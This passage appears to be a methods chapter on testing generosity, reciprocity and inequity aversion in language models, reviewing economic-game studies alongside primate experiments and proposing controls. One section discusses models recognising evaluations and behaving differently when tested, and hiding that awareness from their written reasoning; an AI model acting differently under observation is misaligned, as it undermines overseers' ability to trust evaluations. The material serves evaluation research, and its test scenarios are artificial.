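Polachek and colleagues faced this problem when they tested ten models with imaginary rupees. They adapted a 2011 experiment in Northeast India in which the largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The models divided sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees as dictators and as proposers in the ultimatum game, 150 times in each condition.

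People in the original experiment offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did so consistently, and it offered about 2 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for people. The other nine models' offers stayed roughly flat or moved up and down. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent on average and DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 percent. Half the models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators, as a player would if worried that the offer might be refused.

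A model that offers 45 percent whether the sum is 20 rupees or 200,000 may be firmly committed to fair division, or the number of rupees may make no difference to it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the promised cash did not exist. The amounts did have some effect, though, since nine of the ten models tended to offer less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees of existing wealth. That wealth had made no significant difference to people's offers.

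The prompts were also far from neutral. Polachek and colleagues told every model to respond as if it were human, and kept a passage from the 2011 instructions explaining why the smallest possible offer could earn the proposer the most. The 2011 team had included that passage to produce low offers that responders might refuse. The average offers are therefore weak evidence of how fairly the models behave without explicit rules. Comparisons between stakes are more reliable because the wording stayed the same across them.

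Scoring a game in points avoids pretending to pay the model, but neither points nor promised cents give it anything it can use. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the conversion from points to money on the grounds that models need no incentive to play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) changed "points" to "cents" to give the models an incentive.

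Making the payoffs larger doesn't obviously help. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), multiplying the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling did change cooperation. When the payoffs were fractions below one, some models even cooperated more with selfish instructions than with cooperative ones. That seems unlikely to be a response to cost, since rescaling doesn't change the game's incentives.

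Researchers often make points matter by telling the model to maximise them. Giving up points then becomes a sacrifice, but the prompt now contains an explicit rule that may discourage the behaviour the researchers are looking for.

Progress on an assigned task is a better thing for the agent to give up. Developers train assistants to finish the tasks users give them, so an agent should already favour finishing its task. In the credits scenario, a gift of 15 credits leaves agent A with 25 credits for 35 searches, and the researcher can count the 10 searches it can't run. This design assumes that the model connects having fewer credits with producing a less complete report, and that its training favours a complete one.

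A model that gives up task progress also sets back the user who wanted the report. If it keeps its credits, it may be acting out of loyalty to that user, but selfishness would look the same in the payment log. Comparing a version in which both reports are for the same user with one in which they are for different users shows how much this loyalty affects the model's choice.

A researcher can also stipulate pain or pleasure, for example by adding a rule that keeping the credits will cause the model intense pain. The researcher might assume that this sentence puts the model in a state that is bad for it, or only that the model treats the sentence as a reason to choose differently. Choices can test only the second, weaker assumption. A model that gives up credits to avoid stipulated pain may be continuing the text as a person in pain would. The result shows how strongly the word "pain" affects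 the choice compared with the other things in the prompt, but not whether the model feels any pain.

Whatever the currency, the researcher needs to test whether the model values it when no partner is present. The researcher can offer the model a choice between keeping 20 credits and discarding 10 of them for no benefit. If it discards credits as readily as it shares them, sharing them was apparently no sacrifice. Varying the size of the gift also helps, since a model that gives away 20 credits as often as 2 may not be weighing the loss at all.

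### Asking the model or letting it act

The cheapest test is to describe the situation and ask the model what it would do. Researchers can run it thousands of times and control the wording closely, but no credits are actually transferred.

The way a researcher collects a model's answer can change it. Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave three small models 121 games with different payoffs. When they asked Llama for only the label of its choice, it cooperated almost at random. When they led it through reasoning steps and had a second model filter out illogical answers, its choices closely resembled people's, with a correlation of 0.89. The second method may have uncovered a pattern that the first one hid, but the guiding steps and the filter may also have helped create that pattern. Researchers should therefore settle on a method of collecting answers before they see which one gives the more appealing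 result.

In the tool version, agent A has commands for searching, checking balances, sending messages, transferring credits and finishing. The software actually moves the credits, and A's searches fail once its balance reaches zero. The tool descriptions need the same scrutiny as the prompt, since a command called "donate" can hint at the expected behavior as much as an adjective in the prompt can. The model should also make one practice transfer between its own accounts, to rule out the possibility that it fails to share only because it can't use the tool. Agent B shouldn't ask for credits in the main version, because a model that shares on request may only be following an instruction.

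Both versions are worth running and comparing, but in separate sessions. If a model has just written that it would share, that promise is in its prompt, and it may transfer the credits to be consistent. If the model promises to share in 80 percent of the question sessions but transfers credits in 30 percent of the tool sessions, it endorses sharing much more often than it shares. The question version is enough to support a claim about what models approve of, but a published claim about what they do needs the tool version.

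### Whether the model treats the scenario as a test

Evaluation awareness means that the subject model treats a scenario as a test, whether or not it says so. Unlike recognition, it doesn't require the model to connect the scenario with a particular experiment. A scenario with two agents, round-number balances and one conspicuous chance to be generous may look like a test even if it resembles no published study.

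Some researchers tell the model that it is in a study. Polachek and colleagues, for example, began their prompts by welcoming the model to a study of decision-making. Human volunteers also know they are in a study, but developers may have trained a model on many test-like prompts and rewarded the considerate answer.

A remark such as "this looks like an evaluation" in the visible reasoning is good evidence that the model is aware of being tested. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that it is unaware, partly because many tests leave the model no room to make one. Polachek and colleagues asked only for a number. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked only for the name of an action in the runs described above, yet their smallest model cooperated in 2 percent of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and in 51 percent when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. That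 result concerns recognition of the game, but it shows that how a task is presented can change behaviour without leaving any trace in the text.

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its choice, as Turpin and colleagues showed in experiments with planted biases. Training could make this worse if developers penalise replies that mention being tested, because the model may learn to stop mentioning it while behaving as before.

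Varying the cues that suggest a test can help show whether they affect the model's behaviour. The researcher can run the credit-sharing scenario unchanged, then with a sentence announcing a test, and then as part of ordinary work with untidy files and unrelated messages. If the model shares more when a test is announced and less during ordinary work, it is probably responding to the prospect of evaluation. Equal rates of sharing are harder to interpret, because the model may have treated all three versions as tests.

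The researcher can also mix transcripts of the scenario with transcripts of real work and ask the model, in a separate session, which are tests. If it picks out 18 of 20 test transcripts and wrongly picks only 3 of 20 real ones, the scenario isn't realistic enough. Such a result shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it did so during the original run.

### Checklist

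Each control below weakens a particular rival explanation. None of them can rule out a norm that post-training rewarded.

| Control | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Remove personas, moral words and instructions to maximise points | The model followed a hint or an instruction |
| Randomise the order of options and use neutral labels | The model favoured a position or a word |
| Keep the payoffs and change the story | The model imitated how people behave in that kind of story |
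| Keep the story and change the payoffs so that the familiar choice loses | The model recalled a known experiment |
| Ask afterwards what each option would have paid | The model misunderstood the rules |
| Offer the same resource with no partner present | The gift cost the model nothing |
| Vary whether the partner's work is for the same user | The model was being helpful to the user |
| Let the model act with tools in fresh sessions | The model approves of the behaviour but doesn't do it |
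| Announce a test in one version and hide it in ordinary work in another | The model wanted to look good to an evaluator |
| End all contact with the partner after the choice | The model expected something in return |

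## Testing for reciprocity

In de Waal's chimpanzee colony, adults shared more food with whoever had groomed them that morning. De Waal and his colleague Sarah Brosnan distinguish three mechanisms that could produce exchanges like this:

- In symmetry-based reciprocity, two animals treat each other well because they are close. Two sisters who borrow each other's clothes aren't repaying particular loans.
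- In attitudinal reciprocity, an animal carries over its partner's attitude from their last encounter. A man who had a friendly chat with his neighbour yesterday may hold the door for him today without thinking about who owes what.
- In calculated reciprocity, an animal keeps account of what it has given and received, like flatmates with a list of who bought the milk.

De Waal (2000) tried to rule out symmetry in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*. He put two adult females on either side of a mesh, gave one of them pieces of apple for 20 minutes, then gave the other pieces of carrot for 20 minutes. Each monkey could let her neighbour take food through the mesh. Monkeys who shared a lot tended to have partners who also shared a lot, but friendship alone would produce that. De Waal therefore tested each of 16 pairs six times, and found that sharing in the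 two directions rose and fell together from test to test. A friendship changes little between tests, so it can't explain this pattern.

De Waal also tested monkeys holding food with no partner present, and pairs in which both monkeys had food. These controls showed that the monkeys weren't just staying near a companion they liked and dropping food there, since they also held back more of the better foods. He concluded that each monkey remembered how the other had just behaved and mirrored her attitude. A monkey that kept accounts would have behaved in much the same way, so the experiment is stronger evidence against symmetry than for attitude over accounts.

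All three mechanisms have counterparts in tests of language models. Symmetry can mislead researchers whenever a model plays a copy of itself. Suppose a friendly story makes both copies cooperate and a hostile story makes both defect. If the researcher pools the two sets of games, each copy will seem to match its partner, although neither is responding to what the other did. A model can also pick up a friendly or hostile tone from earlier messages, much as a monkey picks up an attitude. Keeping accounts is probably the most demanding of the three for a monkey, but it may be the easiest for a language model, because the prompt often contains a complete record of who gave what.

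### The core measure

The basic test varies only the partner's earlier act and measures how much the subject model's behaviour changes. In a game with two choices, the measure is

R = P(cooperate after the partner cooperated) − P(cooperate after the partner defected)

where P is the share of runs in which the subject cooperates. A subject that always cooperates scores 1 − 1 = 0. The strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, scores 1 − 0 = 1. Most real subjects fall somewhere between the two.

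| Subject | After cooperation | After defection | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Mixed, generous | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mixed, stingy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two mixed subjects are equally reciprocal, though one cooperates far more often than the other. An overall cooperation rate can't show how reciprocal a subject is. If the partner cooperates half the time, the generous mixed subject cooperates in 75 percent of rounds, and so does a subject that ignores its partner and cooperates three times out of four. R can also be negative, when a subject exploits kind partners or tries to win over unkind ones.

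A third condition, in which the partner has not yet acted, shows whether the subject rewards kindness or punishes unkindness. If the generous mixed subject cooperates 85 percent of the time with a new partner, kindness adds only 5 percentage points and unkindness subtracts 25. Its reciprocity is then mostly punishment, although a subject that starts at 85 percent has little room to cooperate more.

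The researcher should script the partner's moves. If two models play freely, the partner's behaviour depends partly on what the subject did earlier, and some situations may rarely occur. Models playing copies of themselves may cooperate in nearly every round, as some did in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study. A partner that cooperates 95 percent of the time defects only two or three times in a 50-round game, too few to estimate how the subject responds to defection.

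### Controls

A positive R shows that something about the earlier event changed the subject model's behaviour, but it does not identify what. In the credits scenario, suppose agent A, the subject model, runs out of credits on Monday, and agent B either sends it 10 or declines to. On Tuesday B runs out. If A shares in 70 percent of runs after the gift and 30 percent after the refusal, R is 0.4.

Part of that difference may come from the credits. After the gift, A has 10 more credits, so sharing is less of a sacrifice, and B has 10 fewer, so sharing may make the two more equal. In the chance control, an automatic reallocation either moves the same 10 credits from B to A or leaves them with B, and B has no say. If A then shares in 55 percent of runs with the transfer and 35 percent without it, the credits alone account for 0.2 of the difference, and the remaining 0.2 is A's response to B's decision.

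The researcher can also replace B with a new agent, C, on Tuesday. If A is reciprocating directly, it should treat B differently from C. If A helps C as much as it would have helped B, the help is at most generalised reciprocity, and may only show that reading about a kind act makes the model write another one.

To test for long-run self-interest, the researcher can state in the prompt that Tuesday is the last time A and B will ever meet. If A still shares, the researcher should check that A understood this before counting the result as evidence against self-interest.

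Finally, the researcher can delete the record of Monday from the prompt and leave everything else unchanged, which isn't possible in an experiment with monkeys. The subject then can't respond to what B did, so R should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the versions still differ in some other way. Perhaps the opening balances are different, or the software has left a friendly message in the log.

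The researcher can vary B's manners and generosity independently to test whether a model responds to B's tone or to how much B gave. B might send 10 credits with a curt note, or send nothing with a warm apology. A model that mainly responds to tone will favour B after the apology, while one that tracks what B gave will favour B after the 10 credits, and should also repay a gift of 20 credits more generously than a gift of 2.

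### Repeated games

The studies in the rest of this section tested models released by early 2025. We can learn little about current systems from their results, but their designs show what this kind of evidence can support.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 8 points if they cooperated and 5 if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. The prompt included the number of rounds (ten), the history so far and the two options, labelled J and F. The models played one another and three scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game.

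The scripted partners make it possible to calculate a rough version of R from the published defection rates.

| Model | Cooperation with the partner that always cooperated | Cooperation with the partner that always defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 10% | 20% | −0.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 10% | 60% | −0.5 |

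GPT-4 would have scored 1 without the opening round, when it had nothing to respond to. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated with everyone, which could reflect either unconditional kindness or a habit of picking one option. That habit was common enough among smaller models that Akata and colleagues left them out of the main experiments. The negative score for text-davinci-003 is hard to interpret because it cooperated in nine rounds out of ten with the partner that defected once. Each percentage comes from a ten-round game at temperature zero, so small differences are weak evidence.

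GPT-4 never cooperated again after the third partner's single defection, which shows a weakness in R when it is calculated only from the previous move. GPT-4 defected in round 2, right after the partner's defection, and in every later round, when it was responding to cooperation. Within that game R is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, although the partner's first move changed how GPT-4 played for the rest of the game. Comparing round 2 across partners gives R = 1, because GPT-4 cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection. A researcher also needs to look at later rounds to see how long the response lasts.

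This unforgiving play earned GPT-4 90 points and left its partner with 10. Tit-for-tat would have retaliated once and then returned to cooperation, giving each player 74. GPT-4 scored 16 points more than it would have with tit-for-tat, but the pair's total was 48 points lower.

Akata and colleagues changed the option labels, their order, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4's refusal to forgive largely remained. Two other changes made a difference. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. People also become more forgiving when they know that partners can make mistakes. The remark about mistakes may have led GPT-4 to treat the defection as an accident, but it may also have worked as a hint to forgive.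 A better test would describe the defection as accidental in one version and deliberate in the other, with no general remark about mistakes in either.

In the last round, GPT-4 kept cooperating with the partner that always cooperated, although defecting would have earned it 10 points instead of 8. This is evidence against self-interest only if GPT-4 took into account how much of the game was left. But GPT-4 also failed to adjust when Akata and colleagues varied the probability that the game would continue, which they took as a sign that it may not plan ahead.

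GPT-4 treated cooperative and uncooperative partners so differently that the experiment quite clearly distinguishes its behaviour from general niceness. But the experiment lacks the chance control, so GPT-4 may have been responding to its losses rather than to the partner who caused them.

### Trust games

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players began with 12 points. The sender could give 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to the receiver. The gift was tripled, and the receiver could then return points from both the tripled gift and its own 12. Some games lasted one round and others six. In a third version, a die roll after each round could end the game early.

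In one-round games, the chatbots sent about half their points, as people did, and returned 23 to 32 percent of what they could, compared with 17 percent for people. To tell reciprocity from general generosity, the researcher has to compare the proportions returned after small and large gifts. A receiver that always returns a quarter of its points gives back 6 out of 24 after a gift of 4 and 12 out of 48 after a gift of 12, so the amount doubles even though the receiver is no more generous.

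Ou and colleagues made this comparison in the longer games. Players in these games choose amounts instead of yes or no, so the counterpart of R is a slope, which shows how much one player's proportion changes with the other's. A slope of 0.32 means that receivers return about 3 percentage points more when the sender gives 10 points more. They call these figures correlation coefficients, but a correlation can't exceed 1, and the figure for people is 1.43.

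| Player | Receiver's response, six rounds | Receiver's response, die version | Sender's response, six rounds | Sender's response, die version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | – | 1.43 | – |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Bard | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

People responded strongly to how their partner had treated them, but the chatbots hardly responded. Ou and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' occasional responses were probably random. That fits Bard, whose slopes changed sign between versions, but Claude was more consistent. In both versions, it returned slightly more after larger gifts as a receiver, but as a sender it gave less after generous returns, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

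The set-up may have hidden a real tendency to reciprocate, or made one appear where none exists. Each chatbot played against itself, and a single inquiry covered 30 one-round games or five longer ones. The same conversation contained both players' moves, so neither side faced an independent partner. Using scripted partners in separate sessions would show much more clearly whether the chatbots reciprocate. The human figures also come from a narrow group, 82 women who had taken part in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

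The human data support measuring niceness and reciprocity separately. Ou and colleagues compared people who had given away less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game with people who had given at least 15. The selfish group was about as responsive to its partners as the unselfish group, with slopes of 1.38 and 1.31 respectively as senders, and 0.33 and 0.32 as receivers.

In the one-round game, chatbots and people both sent about half on average. They differed much more in how they responded to a partner, which a study that reports only average gifts would miss.

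### Direct and indirect reciprocity

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) use R itself as their measure. A later version of the paper covers eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four LLaMA models from Meta and two models from Mistral. In the test of direct reciprocity, player A chooses between two divisions of points, one kinder to the subject model than the other. The subject model then chooses between two divisions that affect A. In the test of indirect reciprocity, A's choice affects a third player, and the subject model sees that choice before deciding how to treat A.

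In both versions, every model except Mistral 7B, one of the smallest of the eight, was kinder to A after A had been kind. The GPT models responded most. In the LLaMA models and the larger Mistral model, Mixtral, A's kindness raised the rate of kind choices by up to 20 percentage points. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made little difference to the three models that Leng and Yuan retested.

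Because only A's earlier choice differs between the two conditions, general niceness can't explain these results. Two other explanations remain, and both arise because the second round in the prompts mirrors the first. One is that the subject model merely copies the number of A's option. Suppose option 1 gives the other player 600 points and the chooser 200, while option 2 gives the other player 200 and the chooser 600. The subject model can then repay A for picking option 1, or retaliate against A for picking option 2, by picking the same option itself. A model that only copied the number would therefore get a perfect score for reciprocity.

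A model that chooses whichever option equalizes the players' totals would also get a perfect score in the direct version. Each player ends up with 800 points over the two rounds if both pick option 1 or both pick option 2. Any other combination leaves one player with 1,200 and the other with 400. The chance control would reveal this strategy, because such a model should equalize the totals even when a die made A's choice.

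The indirect version avoids the problem of equal totals, because the subject model received nothing in the first round and, with these payoffs, option 2 always leaves it closer to A. But the model could still be copying, which would also produce similar scores in the two versions, as Leng and Yuan found in GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 8B and Mixtral. People usually respond more strongly to how somebody treated them than to how that person treated others. Leng and Yuan suggest that training makes models more neutral about who benefited. They may be right, but they would first have to rule out copying by swapping the option numbers in half the runs.

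The workplace scenario has no numbered options to copy. The subject model leads a two-person team and divides a 1,000-dollar bonus with a colleague who contributed equally. GPT-4 gave much more to a colleague who had often helped it than to one it knew nothing about; the averages differed by 4.6 standard deviations. It also gave the colleague who had helped it more than it gave one who had helped other people. LLaMA 3 70B rewarded helpful colleagues too, and gave less to those who had treated it badly. Mixtral treated everyone about the same, which suggests that the smaller effect it showed in the games may not carry over to other settings.

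The workplace results are better evidence of reciprocity for GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, although a team leader might also reward a helpful colleague to encourage more help. A third scenario, about paying social media influencers, is weaker evidence because a brand has an obvious commercial reason to pay less to someone who has criticised its products. LLaMA 3 70B offered more to influencers who had criticised other brands, which is the opposite of indirect reciprocity.

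All the games began by asking the model to imagine it was taking part in a laboratory experiment, so the models may have been predicting what a human volunteer would do. The measured response would still exist, but this possibility makes the games a poor guide to how the same models would treat a partner in ordinary work.

### Reasoning and cooperation

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with related models that answer directly. They ran each model 100 times in one-round games. The figures below are the percentage of runs in which the model cooperated and, for the dictator game, the average share it gave away.

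| Model without reasoning → model with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |

The reasoning models gave less in every comparison. But these are differences in niceness, not reciprocity, because the subject model has no earlier act to respond to in a one-round game of this kind. A reasoning model that rarely cooperates with strangers might still repay a partner who has helped it.

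The two models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent with one step to 33 percent with fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by almost 58 percent. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step is to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That is close to an explicit rule against giving, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from thinking longer and how much from the instruction.

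Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't always make models less generous. Leng and Yuan found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 and Mixtral more prosocial, and LLaMA 3 70B more self-interested. A researcher should test reciprocity with and without reasoning, since reasoning could change a model's general generosity, its response to the partner, or both. If reasoning lowers cooperation from 90 to 50 percent after a kind act and from 60 to 20 percent after an unkind one, the model has become much less generous, but R, the difference between the two rates, is still 0.3.

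Li and Shirado also let models pay to punish players who had failed to cooperate. GPT-4o punished someone who had cheated a third player in 98 of 100 runs, but someone who had cheated GPT-4o itself in only 13. The figures for o1 were 59 and 4. Punishing a cheat could be negative reciprocity, but to show that it is, the researchers would also need to know how often the models punish players who cooperated.

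Their repeated public goods game comes closer to a test of reciprocity. Groups of four GPT-4o models, four o1 models or a mixture of the two played ten rounds. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so they could not plan for a known last round. GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned an average of 3,932 points, while o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time and earned 740.

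In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5 percent and settled below 50. Because the researchers chose who was in each group, a model's partners probably caused the change in its behavior. Both models seem to have reciprocated, with GPT-4o cooperating less with partners that gave little and o1 cooperating more with partners that gave a lot.

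Wealth could explain part of the second change. In preliminary trials, o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more to spend, and in mixed groups it earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. Li and Shirado kept the amount available in each round small to limit this effect. A stronger test would replace the other three players with scripts and, in a control condition, pay o1 the same income by chance. If o1 cooperated more only when the income came from other players' contributions, that would be good evidence of reciprocity.

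### Known strategies

A model can pass most of these tests by playing a strategy it has read about. Tit-for-tat became famous after the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980, and many textbooks describe it. GPT-4's behaviour in the experiment by Akata and colleagues matches another textbook strategy, grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner's first defection and then always defects. We can't tell from a high R whether GPT-4 was responding to bad treatment or had recognised the game and chosen a standard strategy.

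Their neutral labels and cover stories make simple recall less likely, but the payoffs and the ten rounds still make the game recognizable as a prisoner's dilemma. Leng and Yuan reduce this problem by using a less famous game, but its mirrored options let a model simply copy A's move instead of responding to A's kindness. Their workplace scenario guards against recall best, because dividing a bonus with a colleague isn't a standard game with a standard strategy. Ou and colleagues found so little response to partners that there is hardly any reciprocity to explain. Li and Shirado's one-round games can't distinguish reciprocity from niceness, and their group game doesn't show whether the models were reciprocating, getting richer or following a familiar rule about free riders.

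A test can make a known strategy less useful by giving the two sides different things to do. In the credits scenario, B might earlier have stayed late to fix A's broken search tool, or have left it broken. B now needs credits, so A can't copy what B did. To help B in return, A has to work out that the repair was a favour and that giving credits would be a suitable way to return it.

The researcher can also test a case where the move labelled "cooperate" is unkind. Suppose the model is player A, and player B presses a button marked "cooperate" that, according to the rules, deletes A's saved work. Under tit-for-tat based on the labels, A would cooperate in return, but a model that responds to how B treated it should be less generous to B, provided it has noticed what the button does and knows that B knew too.

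## Testing for inequity aversion

To test for inequity aversion, a researcher varies what the partner gets and keeps the partner's conduct the same, whereas a test for reciprocity varies the conduct. The best-known example is the capuchin experiment with cucumber and grapes, in which inequity aversion and disappointment are hard to tell apart. The same problem arises with language models, because a model may react to a better reward in the prompt no matter who receives it.

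### The capuchin experiment

*Monkeys reject unequal pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003) tested five female brown capuchins that knew how to trade tokens for food. In each trial, two monkeys were side by side, and a human experimenter gave each a token to hand back for a piece of food. The partner traded first, in view of the subject, and the subject then traded for a piece of cucumber. Capuchins normally eat cucumber readily, but they much prefer grapes.

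The subject's own reward never changed. The experiment took place at Emory University, and the university's report, *Yerkes study* (Duncan, 2003), gives the share of trades that subjects completed in each condition.

| Condition | What happened next door | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The partner traded a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | The partner traded a token for a grape | 60% |
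| Effort control | The partner got a grape for less work | 20% |
| Food control | A grape went into an empty cage | 55% |

A trade could fail because the monkey kept the token or because she refused the cucumber. Some monkeys threw it at the experimenter. This was unusual for them. In a passage of their paper reproduced in Decision Science News' *Nonhuman primates discovered to have a sense of fairness*, Brosnan and de Waal report that their capuchins had failed to return a token in less than 5 percent of trials over two years of trading.

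The monkeys refused cucumber slightly more often when the grape was in an empty cage (the food control) than when a neighbour got it. The fall from 95 to 60 percent may therefore be due only to cucumber being less appealing next to a grape, rather than to resentment. Fletcher (2008) recounts that Wynne raised this objection in 2004.

In their reply, Brosnan and de Waal pointed to a trend that isn't visible in the averages. Over the course of the trials, refusals became more common when a partner received the grapes and less common when the grapes were merely visible. This difference was not significant in their original statistical test, but it was in a second test that compared the slopes. The pattern is interesting, but it comes from five monkeys, and they chose the second test after the objection. Fairness also isn't needed to explain it. Watching a neighbour repeatedly eat grapes may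 keep a monkey thinking about them, while a monkey may lose interest in a grape that nobody eats.

The result of the effort control is harder to explain as disappointment. Subjects completed only 20 percent of trades when the partner got a grape for less work, compared with 55 percent when the grape went into an empty cage. A monkey that merely wanted a grape should have behaved more similarly in the two conditions. But seeing grapes given for so little work may have made trading seem pointless.

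The empty cage is an imperfect control because it removes the partner along with the inequality. Several later studies kept the partner. The experimenter showed both animals a grape, put it away, and rewarded both with the less attractive food. If an animal refuses more often when its partner gets the grape than when both have only seen one, the partner's reward seems to matter.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

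A study of five monkeys is too small to settle the question, and most later studies were also small. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) therefore asked other researchers for their raw data. They obtained it for 23 of 30 eligible publications, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal could accept or reject a reward while a partner did equally well or better, and 20 of the 23 used token exchange.

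Ritov and colleagues ran three analyses that each predicted whether an animal would refuse in a given trial. All three allowed the effect to differ between species, studies and individual animals. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of refusal.

| Comparison | Change in odds of refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does better, against all other conditions | +29% | −3% to +72% |
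| Better food in view, against no better food in view | +67% | +11% to +160% |
| Partner gets the better food, against the food only being shown | 0% | −32% to +41% |

The top row is the analysis that Ritov and colleagues registered in advance, and its effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The middle row shows a significant disappointment effect, large enough to raise a refusal rate of 20 percent to about 29 percent. However, this comparison includes the unequal trials, because the animal can also see a better reward when a partner gets it. The bottom row separates inequity from disappointment by using only trials in which the animal could see a better reward, from the 17 studies that included a condition with disappointment but no inequity. In these trials, giving the better reward to a partner did not increase refusals further.

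Ritov and colleagues repeated the analyses on only the species that earlier studies had reported as inequity averse, then on the primates among them, and then on chimpanzees and capuchins separately. They found no significant inequity effect in any of these groups, which makes it less likely that species with no sense of fairness had diluted the overall result.

"No evidence for" is the right wording in the paper's title because the intervals leave room for an effect. The bottom row is compatible with a partner's luck raising the odds of refusal by 41 percent. For capuchins alone, the same comparison used 30 animals from three studies and estimated a 39 percent rise in those odds, with an interval from a 14 percent fall to a 129 percent rise. Capuchins, the monkeys that started the debate, could therefore have a sizeable aversion to inequity that these data are too sparse to detect. The disappointment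 effect was not significant in capuchins or chimpanzees alone either.

Seven eligible studies are missing, but only one of them reported inequity aversion, so including them would probably not have changed much. Ritov and colleagues' exclusions matter more. They left out experiments with groups, tasks that two animals complete together, and all studies of dogs. The dog studies, which usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up, have often reported inequity aversion.

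Defenders of animal inequity aversion can also cite a review published ten years before the meta-analysis, in which Brosnan and de Waal (2014) described widespread evidence that animals react to getting less than a partner in species that cooperate with individuals other than mates and kin. Others argue that the effect depends on details such as how hungry the animals are, whether they sit side by side, and how much better the better food is. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger and the difference between the foods should also affect disappointment, which they did find in their data. This is a good reply about hunger, but it barely addresses seating or how well the two animals know each other.

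An animal may be disappointed with the food, with the human who had a grape but gave it cucumber, or both. Using a machine to dispense the food rules out disappointment with the human, but only two of the 23 studies compared human and machine distributors. Similarly, a subject model that complains about low pay may be objecting to a mean employer without caring what its partner earns.

### Refusing cucumber and refusing an offer

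Refusing an unequal reward can either increase or reduce inequality. A monkey who refuses cucumber while her neighbour gets a grape falls further behind. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 also takes 8 dollars away from the proposer, so both end with nothing.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed economists' usual formula for inequity aversion in 1999. It lowers a player's satisfaction by α for each unit the player is behind and by β for each unit the player is ahead. Suppose a monkey is offered cucumber, worth 1 to her, while another monkey gets a grape, worth 4. If she accepts, she is 3 behind and her satisfaction is 1 − 3α. If she refuses, she gets nothing, is 4 behind, and her satisfaction is −4α. Accepting is better by 1 + α, so a monkey with these preferences would never refuse the cucumber, however strongly she dislikes being behind.

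Brosnan and de Waal acknowledge that their monkeys could not change how rewards were divided. They say they wanted to see whether capuchins would recognise inequality and react to it, which they consider a precursor of the human response. A refusal could then be a protest, perhaps aimed at getting the experimenter to give a better reward. People protest in this way too. In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer loses it while the proposer keeps the rest, and people still turn down unfair offers.

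An experiment with children shows how to get round the problem. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) sat pairs of children aged 4 to 9 on either side of a device with two trays of sweets. One child controlled the device. The trays might hold one sweet for each child, one for the deciding child and four for the other, or the reverse. Pulling a green handle tipped each child's sweets into their own bowl, and pulling a red one tipped all the sweets into a middle bowl. Refusing an unequal split this way removed the inequality, because neither child could keep the sweets in the middle bowl.

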